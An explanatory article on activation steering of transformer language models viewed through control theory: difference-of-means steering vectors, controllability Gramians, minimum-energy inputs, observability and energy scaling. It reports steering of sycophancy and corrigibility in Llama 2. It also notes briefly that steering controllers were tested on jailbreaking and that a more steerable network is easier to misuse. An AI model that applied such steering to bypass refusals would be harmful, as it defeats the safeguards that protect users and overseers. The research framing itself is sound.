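# Designing neural networks to be steerable with controllability analysis

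## Activation steering as a control problem

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behaviour while it runs. An operator adds a chosen vector to the network's activations, the values it computes at intermediate layers, and leaves the weights unchanged. Control engineers use controllability analysis to determine which states they can push a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, into from its current state, and how hard the push must be. In the past few years, several groups have applied this analysis to activation steering by treating the network as the system and the added vector as the push. If this works, engineers could calculate how steerable a network is before trying to steer it, and might be able to choose an architecture or training method that makes it more steerable.

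### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

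Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A token's activation at a given layer is the content of its stream at that point. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Steering by adding a vector uses the same operation as every layer, which is a large part of why the residual stream is the usual place to steer.

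The commonest recipe for choosing the vector is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, recorded the activation at that letter, and averaged the differences:

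$$v = \text{mean}(a_{\text{with}}) - \text{mean}(a_{\text{without}}).$$

Since the two runs differ only in the letter, most of what is particular to the question cancels. Steering then adds a multiple of $v$ at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. In one example, a user tells Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert and asks for its opinion. With twice the sycophancy vector added at layer 13, the reply is that this is a great idea. With twice the vector subtracted, the reply is a warning about sugar, calories and fat.

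Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 by trying every layer and keeping the one with the largest effect. They also chose the size of the multiplier by trial, after finding that large multipliers made the text worse. The results varied between behaviors. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (here, whether the model consents to changes its developers want to make), the larger Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 when unsteered, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy the same three figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic, and the method included nothing that would have predicted this.

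Later results have been similar. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which steering was fragile and very sensitive to the chosen strength, and in which one fixed strength worked poorly across varied inputs. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains why this happens in general: a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on all the computation that follows. Practitioners allow for this informally. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) injected its vector at layer 40 to leave half the network for it to act on. That choice rests on a sensible guess about how a disturbance travels through layers, and control theory offers a way to compute this effect.

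Steering also has some scientific interest apart from engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a causal test: if pushing activations along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the network uses the direction to produce that behaviour.

### Depth as time

A control engineer describes a system by its state, the input an operator can apply, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. A steered network can be described in the same terms.

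| Control engineering | Steered network |
|---|---|
| Time step | Layer |
| State | Activation at that layer |
| Input | Vector added at that layer |
| Readout | Concept score, for example how toxic the activation looks |
| Horizon (number of steps) | Number of layers |

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the rule as

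$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k) + u_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the activation entering layer $k$, $f_k$ is everything the layer does (including carrying the old vector forward), and $u_k$ is the added vector. In an ordinary run every $u_k$ is zero. In the dessert example $u_k$ is twice the sycophancy vector at layer 13 and zero everywhere else. Some authors add the input before the layer instead of after it, which changes the bookkeeping and little besides.

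Treating activation steering as a control problem means treating depth as time. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the process stops after a few dozen steps whether or not it has settled. Textbook ideas about long-run behaviour therefore need care. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that the common difference-of-means methods amount to proportional control, in which the push is proportional to the gap between where the activations are and where the operator wants them. Proportional control is known to leave a steady error under a persistent disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated that error in a trained model with three billion parameters and in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, many more than most networks have.

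The analyst must also decide what to count as the state. Strictly, it is the activations of all the tokens together, which is how Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) define it in *Controllable AI*. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, keep only the last token's activation and freeze the others at their unsteered values. Skifstad and colleagues also intervene on the last token alone. Keeping only the last token's activation gives a single vector of fixed length, which is far easier to handle. But when an operator steers every position in a reply, as Panickssery and colleagues did, attention carries the changes at earlier positions forward to the last one, and a model with a frozen context cannot represent this effect.

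The readout is usually a dot product, $y = v^\top x$, which measures how far the activation points along the concept direction $v$. Nettasinghe and Joseph take it at the final layer, while Skifstad and colleagues take it at every layer and set a target for each. Each readout is a single number, while the state has thousands, so controlling the readout is different from controlling the state. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from a starting state to any other state. Someone who wants less toxic text needs output controllability, which requires only that the inputs can drive the readout to any value.

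If the operator may add any vector at any layer, they can reach any target activation by waiting until the last step and adding the difference between the current activation and the target. Knowing only that a network is controllable therefore tells a designer almost nothing. It is more useful to know how much input a given change requires, and which changes remain possible when the operator has only a few directions or layers to work with. The amount of input is usually measured as input energy, the sum of the squared sizes of the inputs over all steps.

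Open-loop steering fixes the input vectors in advance, while closed-loop, or feedback, steering recomputes them at each layer from the observed activation, so that a run already close to the target gets a smaller push. Nguyen and colleagues present their method as closed-loop, but Skifstad and colleagues object that it relies on control signals computed offline, which makes it open-loop in effect. The objection seems right when the terms are applied to a single run, because the error that Nguyen and colleagues correct is an average over a training set of prompts and does not depend on the current prompt.

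### Steering by prompt is a different problem

Prompts also steer models, and much of the early control theory of language models was about prompts. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys prompt optimisation, parameter editing and activation-level intervention as ways of directing a model. The shared vocabulary of control theory makes results about these methods look more interchangeable than they are.

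Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a suitable prompt can bring a model to any meaningful state. In their setup, the state is the text so far, each time step adds one token, and a meaning is a class of sentences that count as equivalent. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with small probability, and that under further conditions it can do so almost certainly. They conclude that an adversary could steer such a bot anywhere, but that its designer can shape how tokens are sampled so that the bot turns away before entering an undesirable region. The argument is deductive, so it applies to real models only if they meet its definitions.

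Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured a narrower kind of control, how often a short prompt can make a language model produce a chosen next token. They took passages from Wikipedia, picked a target token for each, and used an optimiser to search for a short string that would make the model produce the target when placed before the passage. With at most ten prompt tokens, they could force the actual next token at least 97% of the time, and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if prompts of up to $k$ tokens miss at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets.

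Those figures suggest that language models are very easy to control, whereas *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found controllability "surprisingly fragile". Cheng and colleagues studied dialogue, treating each turn as a time step, and required that a result be attainable from all or nearly all opening prompts, while reachability requires only one. In a test that Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, the model Gemma3-4B received corrections over five turns about how formal its text should be. The levels of formality it could reach from at least 90% of opening prompts covered barely half the scale. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Bhargava and colleagues let an optimiser choose any tokens, including gibberish, to force a single token, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested whether turn-by-turn prompting can bring whole replies to a chosen level.

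We can't infer much about steering vectors from either finding. Tokens come from a finite list, and the state grows with every token. Classical control tools, which rely on small changes and squared sizes, hardly apply to prompts, so researchers estimate what prompts can reach by search or sampling. These tools at least make sense for activations, which are continuous.

Amo Alonso and Pavone place control by prompt and activation steering in one scheme with four nested time axes. The user and the model exchange messages along the interaction axis. Within one message, the model writes token after token along the generation axis. Each token takes one full pass through the layers, which form the depth axis, and inside each layer attention mixes information along the token axis. Control by prompt acts on the interaction axis, and activation steering acts on the depth axis.

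A calculation along the depth axis covers only one forward pass, and so only one token. A 300-token reply takes 300 passes, and each pass after the first starts from text that earlier, steered passes helped to produce. Skifstad and colleagues plan their inputs for a single pass and reapply the controller for every new token. That may well be good enough, but a guarantee about one pass does not yet cover the whole reply.

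### The case for designing with the Gramian

A designer might want an easily steered network because people could correct its behaviour at run time without retraining it. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, which no training procedure can list in advance, so some control must happen while the model runs. Steering is also quick to set up. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on a thousand examples took ten minutes on two. The difference is small, but it should grow with the scale of the training that steering replaces. An operator can also remove a vector or reverse its sign from one request to the next, which is hard to do with changes to the weights. However, steering does not always combine well with training. When Panickssery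 and colleagues added a refusal vector to a model they had already fine-tuned to refuse, it refused less.

The networks people steer today were not designed for steering. Amo Alonso and Pavone say this is true of every controller in their survey, and write that a discipline of designing models for control from the start "does not yet exist". The controllability Gramian could be the central quantity in such a discipline. It is a matrix that measures how strongly inputs at all the layers together can move the final activation in each direction. In directions where it is large, a small input produces a large change. A designer could compute it for several candidate networks and prefer the one that needs the least input to move the activation in the directions that matter.

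The argument for designing networks to be steerable depends on four premises. Someone who accepts only the first two can use controllability analysis as a diagnostic tool, but has no reason yet to change how they build networks.

1. Layers behave nearly linearly around normal activity. If $\delta x_k$ is the small deviation that steering causes at layer $k$, then $\delta x_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta x_k + B_k u_k$, where $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian (the matrix saying how a small change going in alters what comes out) and $B_k$ says how the input enters. Twice the push then gives twice the effect. The standard Gramian belongs to linear systems, so without this premise there is nothing to compute. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their own linear model as "deliberately local", valid around the path that a particular prompt takes through the layers.

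2. The Gramian then predicts how large an intervention must be and where it should go. This can fail even if each layer is close to linear, because small errors compound over dozens of layers, and because a strong enough push carries the activation out of the region where the approximation held.

3. Small interventions are what good steering needs. The theory minimises input energy, while users care whether the behaviour changes and the text stays sound. The two plausibly go together: large multipliers did spoil the text for Panickssery and colleagues, and Amo Alonso and Pavone favour the smallest sufficient correction because it disturbs the model's natural course least. But size may be the wrong thing to measure. A short vector along a direction to which later layers are very sensitive could do more harm than a long one along a direction they ignore.

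4. Architecture or training can improve the Gramian at acceptable cost. The price might be a model that is worse at its ordinary work. It might also be a model that is easier to misuse, since whatever makes a network respond to its owner's vectors makes it respond to anyone else's who has access to the activations. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Skifstad and colleagues tested their controllers on jailbreaking, that is, on getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

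## The Gramian and the minimum-energy input

Suppose that the first premise holds, and that a small change to an activation passes through each layer as it would through a matrix. The steered network is then a linear system:

$$x(k+1) = A(k)\,x(k) + B(k)\,u(k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The vector $x(k)$ is now the deviation from the unsteered run at layer $k$ (written $\delta x_k$ earlier) and has $n$ entries. $A(k)$ is the layer's Jacobian. The columns of $B(k)$ are the $m$ directions in which the operator may push, and the entries of $u(k)$ are the strengths of the push along each. If the operator has one steering vector per layer, $B(k)$ is that vector and $u(k)$ is its multiplier.

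### What the inputs can reach

A push at layer $k$ enters as $B(k)u(k)$ and then passes through every later layer. Write $\Phi(L,k+1)$ for the product $A(L-1)\cdots A(k+1)$ of the Jacobians it still has to cross, with $\Phi(L,L)$ equal to the identity matrix $I$. In a linear system the effects of separate pushes add up, so

$$x(L) = \Phi(L,0)\,x(0) + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \Phi(L,k+1)\,B(k)\,u(k).$$

A state is reachable if some choice of inputs produces it from $x(0)=0$. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any starting state to any final state. For a linear system, this is equivalent to every state being reachable, because going from $x_0$ to $x_f$ takes the same inputs as going from zero to $x_f - \Phi(L,0)x_0$. A steered network starts with zero deviation, so reachability is enough.

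To test for controllability, put every column that the inputs can use side by side:

$$R = [\,B(L-1),\ \Phi(L,L-1)B(L-2),\ \dots,\ \Phi(L,1)B(0)\,].$$

The reachable states are exactly the combinations of these columns, so the system is controllable when $R$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its columns are independent. If $A$ and $B$ are the same at every step, the test becomes Kalman's rank condition, which requires $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ to have rank $n$. The list stops at $A^{n-1}B$ because higher powers of $A$ add no new directions. A network's layers all differ, so it needs the general test on $R$, where the list stops at $L$ even if more layers would add new directions.

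Nettasinghe and Joseph did their main experiments on GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers and activations with 1,280 entries, and allowed one concept direction per layer. $R$ then has 36 columns, so steering can reach at most 36 of the 1,280 dimensions of the last token's activation, and the network fails the rank test however it is trained. With unrestricted pushes every network passes, so whether a network passes depends much more on which inputs the operator has than on the network.

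### The cheapest input

The rank test also doesn't measure how much effort control takes. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) argue that a network may pass the test and still need an input that no real actuator could deliver. They instead measure the difficulty of control by the input's energy.

Stack all the inputs into one long vector $u$. The operator wants $Ru = d$, where $d$ is the desired final deviation, and wants $\|u\|^2$, the input energy, to be as small as possible. If $R$ has rank $n$, the cheapest solution is

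$$u^* = R^\top (RR^\top)^{-1} d.$$

Multiplying $u^*$ by $R$ gives $d$, so $u^*$ reaches $d$. Any other input that reaches $d$ differs from $u^*$ by some nonzero vector $z$ with $Rz = 0$. The vector $z$ is perpendicular to $u^*$, because $z^\top u^* = (Rz)^\top (RR^\top)^{-1} d = 0$. By Pythagoras, the other input has energy $\|u^*\|^2 + \|z\|^2$, so it uses more energy than $u^*$ to reach the same $d$.

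The matrix $RR^\top$ in this formula is the controllability Gramian. Written out by layer, it is

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \Phi(L,k+1)\,B(k)\,B(k)^\top\,\Phi(L,k+1)^\top,$$

and substituting $u^*$ into the energy gives

$$E_{\min} = d^\top W^{-1} d.$$

Each layer adds a term to $W$ that describes how far, and in which directions, a unit input at that layer moves the final state. No term can reduce $W$ in any direction, so letting the operator use one more layer never raises the minimum energy. The eigenvectors of $W$ are the directions that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalues are the stretch factors. The minimum energy needed to move the final state one unit along an eigenvector is one divided by its eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is zero, $W$ has no inverse and no input can move the state in that direction. A failed rank test appears in the Gramian as a zero eigenvalue.

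The input at each layer is

$$u^*(k) = B(k)^\top\,\Phi(L,k+1)^\top\,W^{-1}d,$$

which Pasqualetti and colleagues state for the case of one fixed $A$ and $B$. The transposed Jacobians carry $W^{-1}d$ backwards from the last layer to layer $k$, as backpropagation carries gradients backwards during training. The formula fixes the whole schedule before the run begins, so it describes open-loop steering.

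A stack of 36 different layers needs a Gramian computed over a finite horizon. Many textbooks and software packages instead compute an infinite-horizon Gramian by solving a single equation that assumes one stable $A$ for all time. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, note that their results carry over to systems whose matrices change with time, as long as the Gramian has a definite start and end. For a network, the computation starts with a zero matrix at the bottom of the stack and, at each layer $k$, replaces the current $W$ with $A(k)WA(k)^\top + B(k)B(k)^\top$.

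### A two-step example

Take a state with two coordinates, the same matrices at both steps, and an operator who can push only the first coordinate:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate carries over unchanged. The second keeps a fifth of its old value and picks up half of the first, and this coupling of 0.5 is the operator's only way to influence it. A push at the last step moves the final state along $B = (1,0)$. A push at the first step passes through $A$ once and moves it along $AB = (1,0.5)$. Therefore

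$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Reaching $(1,0)$ takes energy 1, because the operator can wait and then push by 1 at the last step. To reach $(0,1)$, the operator must first push by 2, because only the first push can affect the second coordinate and only half of it reaches that coordinate. This push also leaves the first coordinate at 2, so the operator has to push by $-2$ at the last step to bring it back to 0. The total energy is $2^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$.

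If the coupling is cut from 0.5 to 0.05, the first push must be 20 and the correction $-20$, so reaching $(0,1)$ takes an energy of 800. Reaching $(1,0)$ still takes 1. Both systems pass the rank test, but the one with weaker coupling needs a hundred times as much energy to reach $(0,1)$.

### Moving a readout instead of the state

Suppose now that the operator cares only about a readout $y = Cx(L)$, where each row of $C$ picks out one quantity of interest. The readout depends on the inputs through $CR$ instead of $R$, and the derivation goes through as before, with $CWC^\top$ in place of $W$. Changing the readout by $\Delta y$ costs at least

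$$E_{\min} = \Delta y^\top\,(CWC^\top)^{-1}\,\Delta y.$$

The system is output controllable when $CR$ has as many independent rows as there are readouts. *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems* (2023) points out that, despite the name, the condition applies to any chosen function of the state, whether or not the system outputs it or the operator measures it.

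In the example, let $C = (1,0)$, so that only the first coordinate matters. Then $CWC^\top = 2$, and moving that coordinate by 1 takes a minimum energy of 0.5, with the operator pushing by 0.5 at each step. This is half the energy needed to reach the state $(1,0)$, because the operator no longer has to hold the second coordinate at zero, and it drifts to 0.25. The minimum energy is still 0.5 when the coupling is 0.05, and even when there is no coupling, in which case the system is not controllable and reaching $(0,1)$ would take infinite energy.

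Reaching a given state can therefore take more energy than reaching its readout value, by any factor. The energy needed to reach a readout value is the minimum over all states that produce it, and the state that achieves this minimum may be far from those that need a lot of energy. Some readouts still take a lot of energy to change. If the readout is the second coordinate, moving it by 1 takes an energy of 4 with the strong coupling and 400 with the weak one.

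Control theorists have found that setting the final values of fewer nodes can also take much less energy in other kinds of simulated networks. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) gives a three-node example in which setting the final values of all three nodes took an energy of 382 and setting just one took 66.3. The paper also proves that removing a node from the list of targets never raises the worst-case energy. In larger simulated networks, with inputs at about half the nodes, the worst-case energy fell roughly exponentially as the share of targeted nodes shrank. The review *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) reports that the reduction can reach several orders of magnitude.

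Controlling more readouts can raise the minimum energy but never lower it. If a user wants less toxicity but the same facts, grammar and tone, the input must change the toxicity readout while holding the others fixed, and each of those adds a row to $C$. Holding everything else fixed requires controlling the full state.

For a single concept score, $C$ is one row, $v^\top$, and $CWC^\top$ is one number. If the operator also has one steering direction per layer, then

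$$CWC^\top = g_0^2 + g_1^2 + \dots + g_{L-1}^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the layer gain, the change in the score per unit of steering at layer $k$. The cheapest schedule pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. Nettasinghe and Joseph derive this schedule without calling anything a Gramian, and found that it also saved energy when they applied it to the full nonlinear GPT-2-large.

Suppose three layers have gains 1, 2 and 2, and the operator wants to raise the score by 3. The minimum-energy inputs are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, with a total energy of 1. Equal inputs at all three layers require an energy of 1.08, and a single input at one of the layers with gain 2 requires 2.25. Spreading the input across layers helps because energy grows with the square of the input, so one large input takes more energy than several small ones with the same total effect.

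The single-readout case is also easy to compute. One backward pass from the score gives its gradient at every layer, and the gains follow from the dot products of those gradients with the steering directions. This avoids the usual method, described in *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018), of computing the full $n \times n$ Gramian and then inverting $CWC^\top$. The result applies to only one prompt because the Jacobians depend on the prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph computed the gains for each prompt and then averaged them. Averaging the Jacobians first would give a different answer, since the gains depend on products of Jacobians.

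Most steering methods that choose their inputs by optimisation do not yet coordinate those inputs across layers. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a controller that measures a concept score at each layer and, if the score is outside an allowed band, adds the shortest vector that brings it back. They call this a per-layer relaxation of the full-depth problem and name coordination across layers as the next step.

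In the two-step example, the per-layer rule brings the first coordinate to 1 by pushing by 1 at the first step and then doing nothing, which uses an energy of 1. Two coordinated pushes of 0.5 reach the same value with an energy of 0.5. The per-layer rule uses more energy, but it makes the score correct after the first step as well as at the end, and it can respond if a run departs from the linear forecast.

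### Five ways to summarise a Gramian

Designers can compare networks using several single-number measures from control theory. The table gives five of them for the two-step example, along with the readout cost for comparison.

| | Coupling 0.5 | Coupling 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $W$ | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of $W$ | 0.117 | 0.00125 |
| Log determinant of $W$ | −1.39 | −5.99 |
| Trace of $W^{-1}$ | 9 | 801 |
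| Condition number of $W$ | 18 | 1,602 |
| Energy to move the first coordinate by 1, second free | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. It adds up the squared effects of unit pushes at every layer and rewards strong responses wherever they occur. It hardly registers the weak coupling, because the easy direction supplies nearly all of it. Summers and colleagues describe the trace as inversely related to average energy, which is too generous. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the actual relation, an inequality:

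$$\frac{\text{trace}(W^{-1})}{n} \ge \frac{n}{\text{trace}(W)}.$$

The left side is the average energy over random unit targets. In the example, it rises from 4.5 to 400.5, while the bound on the right rises only from 0.89 to 1.00.

The trace remains popular because it is easy to optimise. Summers and colleagues proved that each candidate input adds a fixed amount to the trace, regardless of which others are chosen, so a designer can score the candidates separately and keep the best. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that inputs chosen this way may leave the system uncontrollable and often score poorly on the worst-case measure.

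Pasqualetti and colleagues prefer the smallest eigenvalue, whose reciprocal is the energy needed to reach the hardest unit target. This is the right measure if every state must be reachable, but it is misleading if only a few are needed. An activation with thousands of dimensions probably has some directions that nobody will ever want to move it in, and the smallest eigenvalue measures the hardest of these. The trace of $W^{-1}$ averages over all directions, but a few very hard ones dominate the average, as the jump from 9 to 801 shows.

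The determinant is the product of the Gramian's eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of the region that one unit of energy can reach. In the example, that region is an ellipse whose area shrinks tenfold when the coupling shrinks tenfold. A large volume doesn't guarantee even coverage, since eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 give the same determinant as 1 and 1. The logarithm of the determinant is convenient for choosing inputs because, as Summers and colleagues showed, extra inputs increase it with diminishing returns. If the starting inputs already make the system controllable, adding the best remaining input one at a time therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain.

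The condition number measures only how much the minimum energy varies between directions. Halving the effect of every input quadruples every energy but leaves the condition number unchanged, so a network that is equally hard to steer in every direction still has the best possible value, 1. Very high condition numbers also cause practical difficulties, even for systems that pass the rank test.

All five numbers also depend on the units of the coordinates. If we measure the weakly coupled system's second coordinate in units a tenth as large, its Gramian becomes exactly that of the strongly coupled system, and its condition number falls from 1,602 to 18, although the system is the same. The energy for a given move doesn't change either. The old target $(0,1)$ is now $(0,10)$, and reaching it still takes energy 800. Two networks may well have activations of very different typical sizes, so a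 designer would have to fix a common scale before comparing them, for instance by measuring each direction relative to its usual variation.

With one steering direction per layer, the Gramian of GPT-2-large has at least 1,244 zero eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, its log determinant is minus infinity, and the trace of its inverse and its condition number are infinite or undefined. These values would be the same for any other network with more dimensions than steering directions, so they can't distinguish between such networks. A designer who knows which readouts matter does better to summarise $CWC^\top$. This is a single number for one readout, and for ten it is a ten-by-ten matrix whose smallest eigenvalue measures how hard it is to change the most difficult combination of those readouts.

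### Observability

Observability is the counterpart of controllability for measurement. A system is observable if its inputs and readouts over time determine its state. The observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction of the state affects the readouts, and it has the same form as $W$ with the matrices transposed and $C$ in place of $B$. As *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (2024) recounts, Kalman proved that a system is observable exactly when its transposed system is controllable, so every theorem about one property yields a theorem about the other.

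Observability matters to feedback steering, which has to read a concept from the activation before correcting it. The symmetry between controllability and observability fails when the operator cares about only part of the state. Suppose the operator cares about the sum of two coordinates that do not affect each other. An operator who can push only the first coordinate can still set the sum to any value, but an observer who sees only that coordinate cannot determine the sum. The duality paper proves that if an observer can recover a chosen function of the state, then an operator can control that function in the transposed system. The sum example shows that the converse is false. An operator may therefore be unable to measure a concept even when a steering vector successfully moves it.

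### Three different matrices called Gramians

The matrix $W$ defined above applies to vectors injected at a network's layers. Two recent papers on neural networks use the terms "controllability" and "reachability" for different matrices, and their results do not apply to steering.

In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) defines the input as the data fed into the network, such as the pixels of an image, and the state as the activations of all the hidden layers, stacked into one vector. Moon treats the whole network as a single step with $A = 0$ and lets $B$ be the Jacobian from the data to the hidden neurons. The Gramian then reduces to $BB^\top$, whose diagonal entries are the squared sensitivities of the neurons to the data. This matrix does not describe the effect of adding a vector at a hidden layer.

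Moon's smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and weights set by hand. At an input of 0.5, the diagonal entries are 0.548 and 0.056 in the first layer and 0.215 and 0.005 in the second, and Moon calls the last neuron almost uncontrollable. The rank test gives a worse result, because with one input $B$ has only one column, so the four neurons can move only together, along a single line. The first neuron's large entry means that changing the data can set that neuron to a chosen value, at least in the linear model, but doing so also moves the other three by fixed amounts.

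Moon pairs $BB^\top$ with an observability matrix $C^\top C$, where $C$ holds the sensitivities of the output to the last hidden layer. Together they yield Hankel singular values, which control engineers use to rank internal directions by how easily inputs excite them and how strongly they affect the output. The small network has one nonzero value, 0.288. With one input and one output, this is the absolute value of $CB$, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, so the Hankel analysis adds little here. Moon presents the work as a preliminary proposal. The sensitivities shrink when the input moves to a region where the activation functions are nearly flat, so a Gramian computed at one input, including $W$, may not describe the network at another.

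*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) uses the covariance of the activations as a reachability Gramian. Hamadouche and Hussain run many data samples through a trained network, record each hidden layer, and compute how much the activations vary in each direction. If independent random inputs of unit variance entered a linear system at every layer, the covariance of its final state would equal $W$. But data samples enter only at the bottom of the network and are far from independent noise, and Hamadouche and Hussain acknowledge that the samples are not control signals in the classical sense. Low covariance in some direction means that ordinary data seldom moves the activations that way, though a steering vector might still do so easily.

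The covariance suits their purpose, which is compression, because a direction that the data never uses is a candidate for removal. They tested a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Keeping 99.99% of the variance required 998 of the 1,024 hidden dimensions, so the covariance alone removed almost none. Weighting each direction by its effect on the output, using a Jacobian-based observability matrix, reduced the count to 277. A network trained from scratch with the reduced layer widths had about a quarter of the parameters and scored 95.45%, against 96.60% for the original. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the same procedure removed 83% of the parameters and left accuracy essentially unchanged at 54.4%.

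Hamadouche and Hussain showed that much smaller networks suffice for these tasks. But they did not train networks of the same size with widths chosen another way, so their experiments don't show that using the Gramians to choose widths works better than guessing. They also did not steer any of the networks, so it is unknown whether the compressed ones are easier or harder to steer than the originals.

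## Why a controllable network can still be impractical to control

In a big network with few inputs, some states can take so much energy to reach that the network is impractical to control even if it passes the rank test. Most results on this problem concern networks such as power grids, in which each node holds one number and passes it to its neighbours along weighted links. For these networks, the matrix $A$ contains the link weights and is the same at every step.

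### Energy and network size

Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a chain of $n$ nodes in which every node passes half its value to the next at each step, and the operator can push only the first. A push of 1 reaches the second node as 1/2, the third as 1/4, and the last as $1/2^{n-1}$. The operator can still move each node separately, so the chain passes the rank test at any length. But the smallest eigenvalue of its Gramian is $2^{-2n+2}$, so moving the last node by 1 takes an energy of $4^{n-1}$, which is 262,144 for ten nodes and about 275 billion for twenty.

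They also prove a general bound. Suppose $A$ is symmetric and stable, meaning that its eigenvalues all lie strictly between $-1$ and 1, and let $\lambda$ be the largest of them in absolute value. If the operator can push $m$ of the $n$ nodes, then

$$\lambda_{\min}(W) \le \frac{\lambda^{2(\lceil n/m \rceil - 1)}}{1-\lambda^2},$$

where $\lceil n/m \rceil$ is $n/m$ rounded up. The proof rests on counting. Each step supplies only $m$ columns of $R$, so the last $\lceil n/m \rceil - 1$ steps supply fewer than $n$, and their pushes leave some direction of the final state untouched. Only earlier pushes can move the state that way, and $A$ has shrunk each of those at least $\lceil n/m \rceil - 1$ times. Adding up the squares of what remains gives the bound.

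In a network with 1,000 nodes and $\lambda = 0.9$, the hardest unit target needs an energy of at least 200 million with 10 inputs. With 100 inputs, the bound falls to about 1.3. To keep the energy under a fixed limit as such a network grows, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes, even though a single input is usually enough to pass the rank test. Clustering doesn't remove this requirement, but it can help the operator place the inputs. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that if the operator drives every node on a boundary between clusters, and enough others to control each cluster, the energy stays below a limit set by the clusters and the links between them, however many clusters there are. But Patankar, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Path-dependent connectivity, not modularity, consistently predicts controllability of structural brain networks*, report that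 modularity doesn't consistently predict how controllable brain networks are.

The bound doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because its Jacobians differ from layer to layer and need not be symmetric or shrink perturbations. The counting argument still holds. GPT-2-large has 36 layers and 1,280 dimensions, so an operator would need at least 36 directions per layer to pass the rank test. With exactly 36, the last 35 layers supply at most 1,260 independent columns, so at least 20 dimensions of the final state depend on what the operator adds at the first layer. The later 35 layers determine how hard it is to move the state along those dimensions, because they change that addition before it reaches the final state.

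### When the calculation itself fails

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tested whether a computer can find the minimum-energy input for networks that pass the rank test. They generated random networks, typically with 100 nodes and an average of ten links per node, with weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. Each node also influenced its own future value, which makes almost any such network controllable from a single node. They chose some nodes at random as inputs, computed the minimum-energy input from the Gramian in double-precision arithmetic, and counted a run as a success if the final state landed within $10^{-6}$ of the target.

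The calculation always failed when only a few nodes received inputs. The success rate rose abruptly from zero to nearly one when around 20% of the nodes received them, and the rise was steeper in larger networks. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes instead of random ones made almost no difference.

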